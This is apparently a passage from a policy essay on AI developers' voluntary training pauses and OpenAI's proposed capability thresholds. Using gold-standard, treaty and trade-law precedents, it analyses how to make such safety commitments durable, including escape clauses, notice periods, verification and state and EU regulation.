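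The 14-day wait delays research by less than 14 days, because researchers can keep using the previous model in the meantime. If a new model would double the speed of research, they do in 14 days with the old one what would take 7 days with the new one, so they lose only a week. If the new model would make research ten times as fast, they lose almost 13 days. The rule therefore has more effect as AI takes over more of the research, which is when Amodei thinks a restraint is most necessary. But the delay can never exceed 14 days per model. For legislation, he suggests starting with a wait of 60 to 90 days, which would delay research by 30 to 45 days if the new model doubled its speed.

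#### What supporters and critics made of it

Investors didn't seem to mind the announcement. Anthropic's shares rose about 7% when the market next opened. One morning's trading is weak evidence, but a sharp fall would have suggested that caution is expensive for a listed company.

More than 100 protesters gathered outside Anthropic's San Francisco headquarters on the day of the listing to demand a ban on recursive self-improvement, Nolan reports. A few days earlier, a coalition led by the Center for AI Safety had declared that Anthropic was not a safe AI laboratory. Some researchers who have broken with the company argue that it has pushed the industry towards self-improving AI.

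Amodei defends Anthropic's strategy as a "race to the top", in which a careful company at the front makes the others more careful. He says that when job candidates choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, which soon take an interest in the practice. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) thinks that this works, but objects that Anthropic also draws the others into racing towards superintelligence and that the safety standard it sets is still far too low. Since Amodei concedes that a company can set an example from second place, Mowshowitz sees less reason for it to be first.

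Others suspect a commercial motive. David Sacks, a former White House adviser, accused Anthropic in 2025 of using fear to obtain regulation that would protect it from competitors. UA.News reports that a draft bill Anthropic was promoting in Congress leaked in October 2026, and that one of its lobbyists then promised to revise it, including the part on whether federal rules would override state ones. In his November essay, Amodei opposes any broad override of state laws, and Mowshowitz agrees with him. The economist Alex Tabarrok answers the general charge by arguing that real regulatory capture happens slowly and out of public view, whereas this debate is very public.

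The suspicion is more plausible about the proposed law than about the delay. Licensed testing and embedded evaluators would probably burden a small rival more than a company worth over a trillion dollars. But the six-week delay binds only Anthropic and benefits its rivals.

### OpenAI's reply

A few hours after Amodei's essay appeared, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published OpenAI's statement, *People must remain in control of the future*. It proposes limits on how far AI may surpass human intelligence. The limits could rise as safety methods and human abilities improve. Developers would agree on a series of capability thresholds, and each developer would have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before crossing a threshold. The first test would be whether people can still monitor what the models are doing.

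OpenAI suggests measuring capability mainly by *perplexity*, which shows how well a model predicts text. If a model divides a text into *N* pieces and gives the correct pieces the probabilities *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on up to *p*ₙ, its perplexity is

(1/*p*₁ × 1/*p*₂ × … × 1/*p*ₙ)^(1/*N*).

A model that gives every correct piece a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8, as if it were choosing each time among eight equally likely options. Better models have lower perplexity.

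Perplexity is easy to calculate but difficult to compare between companies, as Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, admits. One reason is that companies divide text differently. Suppose one model has a perplexity of 64 on a text, and another gives the text the same probability but divides it into twice as many pieces. The second model's perplexity is the square root of 64, or 8, although it predicts the text no better. Companies could correct for this by counting characters and using the same test texts. More seriously, perplexity misses improvements from step-by-step reasoning, as Pachocki also concedes. A company could make a model much more capable in that way without approaching the next threshold. OpenAI does propose using other evaluations too.

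Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* notes that OpenAI doesn't say where the first limit should be, who would check that companies respect it, or what would happen to one that didn't. The article adds that outsiders can't verify OpenAI's published perplexity figures, because they come from the company's internal code. Amodei, who welcomed the figures as a step towards a common measure, wants the law to settle such questions and to let government agencies or licensed testers block the training or release of a dangerous model. Altman called the proposal "a high-level idea" whose details will matter a lot, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026).

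OpenAI's best argument for common standards comes from its own experience. It says its September pause had a "real competitive cost", and that it increasingly makes such decisions without knowing whether other laboratories follow comparable standards. *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (News, 2026) reports that OpenAI wants common standards so that developers can be careful without losing ground to rivals. Anthropic gave much the same reason in February for dropping its promise to pause.

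### Whether anyone matched the restraint

Rivals have been more willing to match promises about oversight than promises to slow down. Altman agreed to embedded evaluators almost at once, and four other companies later accepted a weaker version in the Accord. Letting evaluators in takes some staff time and carries some risk of leaks, but a company can do it without falling behind.

OpenAI did not delay anything in response to Anthropic's delay. Its statement of 30 November mentions only its own pause in September. That pause came two months before Anthropic's delay, so Anthropic could be said to have followed OpenAI's example. Google signed the Accord and took part in METR's pilot exercise, but neither required it to delay anything. Earlier in the year, the head of Google DeepMind had suggested, like Amodei, that no company could slow down on its own without help from regulators.

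The timing of the pauses also limits what they achieve. Suppose two equally advanced companies each pause for six weeks, one in the autumn and the other in the winter. While one is paused, the other keeps improving its models, so the most capable model in the world still arrives roughly on schedule. Pausing together would have delayed it by six weeks. Separate pauses can make each company's models safer, which is what Anthropic says it wants from this one, but they do little to give governments or the public more time.

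### Pausing without a promise

Nine months after giving up its general promise to pause, Anthropic delayed its next model. It said that no incident or credible concern about one had prompted the decision. This counts against the harshest view of the February rewrite, that the company dropped the promise because it never intended to stop. It also gives some support to Anthropic's claim that it can be careful without a fixed rule.

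A pause that nobody has promised is hard for others to plan around. Anthropic was supposed to start training in November, and the public learned of the delay on the last day of that month. A rival that would have stopped if Anthropic did could not arrange this beforehand, and regulators could not count on the delay. If Anthropic had said in the summer that it would wait until it met a stated security standard, or that it would stop for as long as OpenAI did, others could have based their decisions on that.

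Anthropic also decides for itself when the pause ends. It will resume when it is satisfied with its progress, and it has not set a test that others could apply. The old policy had a similar weakness, since Anthropic assessed its own models, but it stated in advance which safeguards had to be in place.

The delay was also fairly easy to bear because Anthropic had just raised a record sum, could continue its smaller research projects, and needed to work on its security anyway. The old promise was meant for a harder situation, in which the safeguards might take a year or more to build and a rival was about to overtake the company. In January Anthropic may have to choose between starting on time and waiting longer while its competitors train their next models. A second delay would be stronger evidence than the first that it is willing to stop, and its embedded evaluators could confirm the delay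 if their access is as broad as Amodei has promised.

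## Design features that make a commitment last

Others can plan around a company's or government's promise only if they expect it to survive a bad year or a change of leadership. Negotiators can make this more likely in several ways, most of which change how the gain from breaking the promise compares with the value of being trusted. Other methods let the party that made the promise relax it temporarily so that it doesn't have to break it.

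### Promises that depend on what others do

A developer that promises to pause only while its rivals also pause takes a smaller risk than one that pauses alone. The condition also gives rivals a reason to pause, because the developer will keep going if they do.

In an invented case with two developers, each gets 4 for a month in which both pause and 2 for a month in which neither does. If only one pauses, it gets nothing and the other gets 5. A developer whose rival will pause unconditionally does best by continuing. If the rival promises to pause only as long as the developer does, continuing brings the developer 5 a month until the rival notices and 2 a month after that. Over a six-month pause, a developer that cheats from the start gains 1, compared with pausing, for each month before the rival notices and loses 2 for each month after, so it comes out ahead only if the cheating stays hidden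 for more than four months.

Each side has less to lose by cheating as the end of the pause approaches. Even if its rival needs only one month to notice, a side gains by cheating in the last six weeks. Conditional promises therefore work best when breaches are easy to see and nobody knows in advance when the pause will end.

Governments seem to behave this way even when their promises carry no such condition. Simmons (2000), in *International Law and State Behavior*, studied an International Monetary Fund (IMF) rule against restricting foreign payments. Governments that had accepted the rule were much more likely to break it when other countries in their region also had restrictions, even after she allowed for economic conditions. She suggests that investors are more forgiving when violations are common, and can't easily punish many countries at once.

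The same mechanism can therefore spread a breach as well as restraint. The nuclear powers' testing pauses have this weakness, since one open test could release all the powers from their pauses. A vague condition makes this weakness worse, because a party that wants to leave can claim someone else has already broken the deal.

### Escape clauses

Before 1914, Britain, France and the United States promised to exchange their money for precious metal at a fixed price. *The Gold Standard as a Rule* (Bordo and Kydland, 1992) argues that everyone understood this promise to have an exception for major wars. A government could stop paying out gold, print money and borrow, as long as it returned to the old price after the war and a period of adjustment.

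Britain used the exception in 1797, suspending gold payments after a run on its banks and under threat of a French invasion. People expected the suspension to last for months, but it lasted 24 years. The war ended in 1815, and the Bank of England then had the return to gold postponed more than once. Parliament finally set a timetable in 1819, and Britain returned to gold at the old price in 1821, although falling prices hurt farmers and manufacturers. Bordo and Kydland count the postponements as departures from the rule, but think the return shows that the rule mattered. The United States suspended payments during its Civil War and resumed them at the old price in 1879, under a law that Congress had passed by a single vote.

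A government with a record of returning to gold could borrow more cheaply in wartime, because lenders expected it to repay them in money worth its old weight in gold. Italy, by comparison, left gold in 1866, a year after adopting it, and ran large deficits. Until it returned in 1883, investors demanded over 2 percentage points more interest from Italy than from France. The gap almost vanished while Italy was on gold, then reopened when it left again in 1894. But investors evidently considered Italy's conduct as well as its legal promise. After 1902 the gap narrowed to about half a point, although Italy had not returned to gold, because its government was by then behaving much as if it had.

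The exception worked partly because anyone can see whether a country is at war. Bordo and Kydland point out that an ideal rule would have many exceptions, but each one makes the rule harder to follow and gives people more reason to doubt that the government means to keep it. The 1944 rule about "fundamental disequilibrium" was much vaguer, and a vague exception can go unused as well as be abused. Bordo writes in *The Bretton Woods International Monetary System* (1993) that the designers wanted adjustable rates, but in practice the rates became almost fixed.

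The gold standard's good record comes mainly from a few rich countries with fairly stable politics, which might have kept their promises anyway. *The Suspension of the Gold Standard as Sustainable* cites surveys in which 21 countries broke the convertibility rule on 38 occasions before the Second World War. That count includes the British and American suspensions, so not every case was a failure. After the First World War, France returned to gold only at a small fraction of the franc's old value. Britain returned at the pound's old value in 1925, but prices fell painfully as a result.

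#### What it should cost to use one

In *The Optimal Design of International Trade Institutions*, Rosendorff and Milner (2001) argue that using an escape clause must carry a penalty. In their model, two countries first bargain over the size of that penalty. They then set their trade barriers each year, while pressure from domestic industries rises and falls unpredictably. Governments use the clause all the time if the penalty is too low, so the agreement achieves little, but a government under severe pressure abandons the agreement if the penalty is too high. The world trade rules they model required a country that suspended a concession to compensate the exporters it harmed or accept equivalent retaliation.

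Suppose again that its partners' trust is worth 90 to the pledging party and defection normally gains it 60, but that a crisis raises the gain to 120. Without an escape clause, the party defects in the crisis and the arrangement ends. With one, it can suspend its promise for a year, accept a penalty and keep its partners' trust. The best penalty is above 60, so that the party does not gain from using the clause in ordinary years, and below 90, so that in a crisis it prefers using the clause to losing that trust.

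Rosendorff and Milner add that escape clauses make agreements easier to reach. A government that knows it can get relief in a bad year has less reason to fight over every term.

By this standard, the clause about careless rivals that Anthropic adopted in October 2024 was too easy to invoke, because the company only had to lobby in return for regulation it already wanted. A better clause might require an outside body to confirm what the rival was doing, and bar Anthropic from selling the new model for some months after invoking the clause. The company could then keep up with a reckless rival in research but would have no commercial reason to exaggerate the threat.

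### Notice before leaving

Helfer (2005), in *Exiting Treaties*, found that the most common exit clause lets a state leave a treaty after a notice period, sometimes only once the treaty has been in force for several years. Few treaties require a state to give reasons for leaving. Arms control treaties often do, but the departing state judges whether its reasons are good enough.

A notice period gives the dependent parties time to prepare and makes leaving less attractive. Suppose the others' trust is worth 45 to the pledging party and defection yields 60, so that without a notice period it would leave at once. If the others stop trusting it as soon as it gives notice, it loses the 45 immediately but must wait for the 60. If each year of delay reduces the value of a gain by 10%, the 60 is worth 54 today if it comes after one year, 49 after two and 44 after three. Three years' notice would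 therefore be just enough to keep the party in.

The Geneva Conventions of 1949, which protect the victims of war, let a state leave on one year's notice. But if the state is at war when it gives notice, it remains bound until peace is concluded and it has finished releasing and repatriating the people the Conventions protect. A state therefore can't wait until it is at war, when it has most to gain from leaving, and then lawfully withdraw before the war ends.

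Helfer explains that strict exit rules make states more willing to rely on each other, but discourage them from joining and from promising as much. Easy exit has the opposite effects. Under strict rules, members may also stay and cheat if keeping the treaty becomes unexpectedly burdensome. Omitting an exit clause doesn't reliably keep members in. Indonesia left the United Nations in 1965, and Poland, Hungary and Czechoslovakia left UNESCO, the UN's cultural agency, in the 1950s. All four returned within a few years and went along with the pretence that they had only paused their participation.

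A state can also use notice of withdrawal as a bargaining tool. The United States once gave notice that it would leave a treaty on airlines' liability for accidents. It got the changes it wanted and cancelled the notice before it took effect. That is a good outcome if the treaty needed changing, but it also means a powerful member can extract concessions by threatening to leave.

An AI developer could promise to give six months' notice before weakening its safety policy, which would give rivals and regulators time to respond. Advance notice of abandoning a currency peg would start a run on the currency, but AI safety policies don't have that problem. Six months is a long time in AI development, though, so a company that feared falling behind would be tempted to change the notice rule too, and someone outside the company would have to enforce it.

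### Collateral and exchange in stages

In a 1983 article, *Credible Commitments*, the economist Oliver Williamson compared some business arrangements to the old practice of exchanging hostages. A factory may have to buy a machine that is useful for only one customer, and if that customer cancels, the machine is worthless. If the customer has paid a deposit equal to the machine's cost and would lose it by cancelling, the customer will cancel only if the goods are worth less to it than the remaining cost of making them.

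Like the penalty for breaking a public pledge, a deposit reduces the gain from defection.

The choice of collateral matters because whoever holds it may be tempted to keep it. Williamson recommends collateral that the giver values highly and the holder doesn't. A developer that deposited money to be paid to its rivals if it broke its pause would give them a reason to accuse it falsely. It would be safer for the money to go to a charity, and for an independent arbitrator to decide whether the developer had broken its pause.

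Governments rarely trust anyone to hold a deposit large enough to keep them to a promise. Companies can use trustees and courts, but the deposit must still match what they could gain by breaking the promise. A $1 billion deposit may be too small for a company that raised $81 billion in a single share sale, since it is a little over 1% of that amount.

Another way to reduce the temptation is to divide an exchange into small steps, as Ukraine and Russia did when they traded warheads for reactor fuel. Suppose each side will hand over goods worth 80 to itself and 100 to the other. If one side delivers everything first, the other can save 80 by keeping its own goods. If they exchange in ten equal steps, a side can save only 8 by stopping, and it gives up a net gain of 2 on every later step. Early in the exchange, a side would lose more by stopping than it would save. In the last four steps, the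 remaining gains total less than 8, so the parties need some further reason to finish, such as aid that arrives on completion.

Two AI developers could also begin a pause in stages. Each would stop training on a tenth of its computers, and once an inspector had confirmed that both had done so, each would stop the next tenth. Neither would ever be far behind the other. But stages only help the developers reach a full pause, not maintain it, because once all the computers are idle, neither developer has a further step to offer in exchange for the other's.

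### Verification by outsiders

Verification shortens the time that cheating can go unnoticed. It also lets an honest party prove that it is keeping its word. Evaluators embedded at AI developers could do both for an AI pause.

An inspector doesn't need the power to punish. The IMF reviewed its members' payment restrictions and published information about them, but very rarely imposed penalties. In Simmons's data, countries that were borrowing from the IMF were more likely to have restrictions, which is hard to explain if the IMF was using its loans to enforce the rule against them. She concludes that traders and investors did most of the enforcing, because they could take their business elsewhere. Her evidence is indirect. For example, compliance was better in countries with a good reputation for the rule of law, which had more to lose, while democracy by itself made little difference.

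If she is right, verification works when the people who read the reports can hurt a violator. An evaluator's report that a firm had broken its pause on training would matter more if large customers had written the pause into their contracts, or if rivals had promised to resume training once they read such a report.

The main drawback of inspections is the loss of secrecy. Leicht argues in *The Early Death of International AI Governance* that inspectors of AI development would need access to information that the United States and China now guard closely, such as model weights and training methods. He accepts that engineers have made verification more feasible, but argues that this doesn't make governments less suspicious of the inspectors. Earlier agreements on civilian technology mostly avoided sharing anything sensitive. AI is more like disarmament in this respect, where inspections have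 been hard to agree on.

### Spreading a promise over several parties

An obvious remedy for an arrangement that depends on one party is to add others. How much this helps depends on how many of the parties must keep their promises for the arrangement to last.

If each party has an independent 5% chance of leaving in any year, a single party's promise has a 95% chance of surviving the year. An arrangement that needs all five of its members has about a 77% chance (0.95⁵), so it is weaker than a single promise. An arrangement that needs any three of its five members fails only if at least three leave, so its chance is about 99.9%.

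Over twenty years, a group of five loses its advantage over a single promise unless new members replace those that leave. Each original member has a 36% chance of remaining after twenty years, and the chance that at least three of the five remain is 25%. The group is safer than a single promise for the first 13 years and less safe after that, because by then each original member is more likely to have left than stayed.

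| Arrangement | Survives one year | Survives 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| One promise | 95% | 36% |
| All five members needed | 77% | 0.6% |
| Any three of five needed, leavers not replaced | 99.9% | 25% |
| Any three of five needed, leavers replaced every five years | 99.9% | 72% |
| Any three of five needed, leavers replaced every year | 99.9% | 98% |

New members therefore matter as much as the number of original ones. The Pacific trade agreement, which has applicants waiting to join, is much better placed to last than a group that nobody else can join. A group of frontier developers would find it harder to replace departing members, since very few companies can train frontier models.

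These figures assume that members leave independently of one another. If each member's 5% annual risk of leaving instead includes a 1% chance of a shock that drives all the members out together, the commitment's chance of lasting twenty years falls from 98% to 81%, even with yearly replacements. If the shared shock has a 4% chance each year, the chance of lasting twenty years falls to 44%, only a little better than with a single promise.

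Withdrawals from treaties seem to cluster. Helfer counted 1,547 withdrawals from multilateral treaties between 1945 and 2004, but only 191 of the 5,416 such treaties concluded after 1945 had lost any members. He infers that some treaties turn out badly for many members, who then leave as a group. The clustering is somewhat overstated, because his count of withdrawals also includes older treaties. Some group departures are also harmless, such as those under certain labour and shipping treaties, where a state automatically leaves the old version when it ratifies a new one.

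His figures also suggest that 5% is too high for an ordinary treaty. In most five-year periods, withdrawals came to between 0.5% and 1.3% of ratifications registered by then, or at most about 0.3% a year. But most treaties require little that a member would be tempted to stop doing. A pause in AI development would require a great deal, and its members would all be tempted at the same time. If one developer made a breakthrough, all the others might feel they had to resume.

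### Whether a legal duty changes behaviour

Many people first suggest strengthening a weak promise by making it legally binding. Simmons's study is one of the best-known attempts to measure whether this works. Article VIII of the IMF's founding treaty requires members to let people buy foreign currency for ordinary payments, such as bills for imports. New members may keep existing restrictions under a transitional arrangement with no time limit. Each government decides when to accept Article VIII, and acceptance is permanent. Simmons could therefore compare IMF members that had accepted the duty with members that had not.

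Simmons used data on 133 countries, averaging about twenty years each, and allowed for growth, trade, the balance of payments and other economic conditions. For a typical country that had just lifted its restrictions, the estimated probability of having them again was 0.87 without the commitment and 0.69 with it. The difference was largest two years after the last restriction, at about 0.27, and had almost disappeared by the sixth year. She concludes that the legal commitment matters most in the first few fragile years, before openness becomes a habit.

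The commitment may also matter a little later than she suggests. After five years, the probability of restrictions was 0.058 without the commitment and 0.035 with it. The difference is small in absolute terms, but it is a 40% reduction, compared with 21% for a country that had just lifted its restrictions. Even with the commitment, though, such a country had a 0.69 probability of having restrictions again.

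The political scientist Jana von Stein replied in *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?* (2005) that governments may accept Article VIII only when they already intend to keep payments free, in which case they would have fewer restrictions even if the commitment did nothing. Researchers can allow for measurable differences, such as growth, but not for a finance minister's private determination to open the economy. Simmons had mentioned the problem in a footnote and thought that her economic variables probably dealt with it. Von Stein developed a statistical method meant to allow for unmeasured differences as well, and concluded that the commitment had little effect of its own.

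Simmons and Daniel Hopkins replied to von Stein in the same journal. They matched countries that had accepted the duty with similar ones that had not, and still found an effect. Matching can't rule out unmeasured differences, and von Stein's method depends on assumptions about those differences. The evidence therefore supports a modest effect at most, and there may have been none.

If von Stein is right, signing still helps the dependent parties identify the governments that mean to comply, but it can't hold a government whose intentions later change, which is when those parties most need the promise to hold. Her objection applies mainly to duties that parties choose to accept, because a law that covers every company of a certain size also binds the unwilling ones.

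### Laws that hold developers to their own frameworks

California, New York and the European Union now require some AI developers to follow the safety frameworks that they themselves have written.

California's law, SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It applies in full to developers with yearly revenue above $500 million that train models using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Each must publish a framework that describes how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks, what thresholds it uses and how it protects its model weights. It must comply with that framework and may not make materially false or misleading statements about its compliance. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation.

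The law doesn't set the thresholds or require anyone to pause. A developer may also rewrite its framework at any time, though if the change is material, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. California could therefore penalize a company for breaking a pause commitment in its framework, but not for deleting the commitment first. A company can also keep its more ambitious promises in a separate document. Anthropic published a compliance framework for SB 53 in December 2025, alongside its Responsible Scaling Policy.

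New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. The version the legislature passed in 2025 would have prohibited developers from releasing models that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The governor negotiated amendments that removed this prohibition and brought the act close to California's law, with higher penalties for repeated violations and a new office to oversee developers.

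The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but the AI Act requires companies that provide the most capable models in Europe to assess and reduce serious risks. Signing the code is the simplest way for them to show that they are doing so. Signatories must set out in advance what level of risk they will accept, and may go ahead with a model only if its risks are within that level. When they change their frameworks, they must record what they changed and why, and send the new version to the EU's AI Office within five business days.

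| | California | New York | EU code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Must the developer follow its own framework? | Yes | Yes | Yes, if it signs |
| May it rewrite the framework? | Yes, with published reasons | Yes, on similar terms | Yes, but it must still satisfy the AI Act |
| Who oversees it? | Attorney general | Attorney general and a state office | The EU's AI Office |
| Highest fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, under the AI Act |

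The EU's rules are the strictest of the three because somebody other than the developer can judge whether a framework is good enough. The possible fines are also much larger. For a company with a turnover of $50 billion, a 3% fine would be $1.5 billion, which is 1,500 times the maximum fine in California. But a company can decline to sign the code, as Meta did, and try to show another way that it complies with the act.

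All three sets of rules give developers a reason to promise less. If a company can be fined for breaking its own framework, its lawyers will prefer vague wording and high thresholds. The AI Office can object to a framework that is too weak, but California's attorney general mostly can't, as long as the framework covers the required subjects.

California could make developers' commitments more durable by requiring advance notice of changes. A developer must currently explain a change to its framework within 30 days after making it. If the state instead required the explanation 90 days before the change took effect, a company couldn't drop a commitment as soon as it became inconvenient. The law could allow faster changes if they made the framework stricter, or in an emergency if the attorney general approved.

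### Agreements without the United States

Most frontier developers are American, and the United States controls much of the supply chain for the chips used to train leading models. An international agreement on AI would therefore seem to depend on the United States, as the gold system did. Leicht writes, "Without the US, most international agreements would be a farce." He also thinks the country has little reason to join, because Americans could restrain their own developers through domestic law alone if they wanted to.

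Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) reach a similar view in *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, a paper for Chatham House, a London research institute. They add that China can't accept inspections that would give outsiders access to confidential model weights. Other countries are mostly too worried about losing access to American or Chinese technology to insist on strict rules.

Neither work concludes that other countries should give up. Wilkinson and colleagues expect that a serious AI crisis could make governments agree to things they now refuse, as the Chernobyl disaster led to international rules on nuclear safety and the financial crisis of 2007–08 led to stricter rules for banks. They want governments to draft treaties in advance, in separable parts, so that negotiators have drafts ready when a crisis comes. Leicht also recommends narrow agreements that respond to a particular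 danger. His models are the Washington naval treaty of 1922, which halted an arms race that Britain could no longer afford, and the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, which he admits didn't last.

The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 was a small test of this idea. It led to pauses at two companies and a voluntary accord at the White House, but not to a treaty. Perhaps the damage was too limited to change governments' minds. A crisis caused by American companies may also push the United States towards domestic measures, as Leicht's account of US incentives suggests.

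A stronger reply is that several authorities can bind an American developer, though the argument treats the United States as a single party. The EU can set conditions for selling models in Europe, and California can regulate companies that do business in the state. Neither needs a treaty or the president's agreement. Their rules already cover the developers that matter most, and if one authority weakens its rules, the other's stay in force.

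This protection has limits. Congress could override state laws, and Washington has pressed the EU to relax its rules on American technology companies. A developer could also avoid the EU's rules by keeping its best model out of Europe and using it internally or selling it elsewhere. Rules for the European market are therefore better at controlling what companies sell there than what they train in an American data centre.

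Some agreements among a group of countries would be useful even if the United States stayed out, just as lower tariffs between Japan and Australia are. The countries could agree to report AI incidents to each other, share safety test results, or require the same tests before a model goes on sale. A limit on training more powerful models would not be useful without the United States, because most of the companies it was meant to restrain would be outside the agreement.

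Even the useful agreements could lose several members in the same week if Washington threatened to restrict chip sales, because most of the likely members buy their advanced chips from American companies. Adding a sixth or seventh member with the same supplier would do little to reduce this risk. A member with its own source of computing power would make the group much safer, but there are hardly any candidates apart from China.
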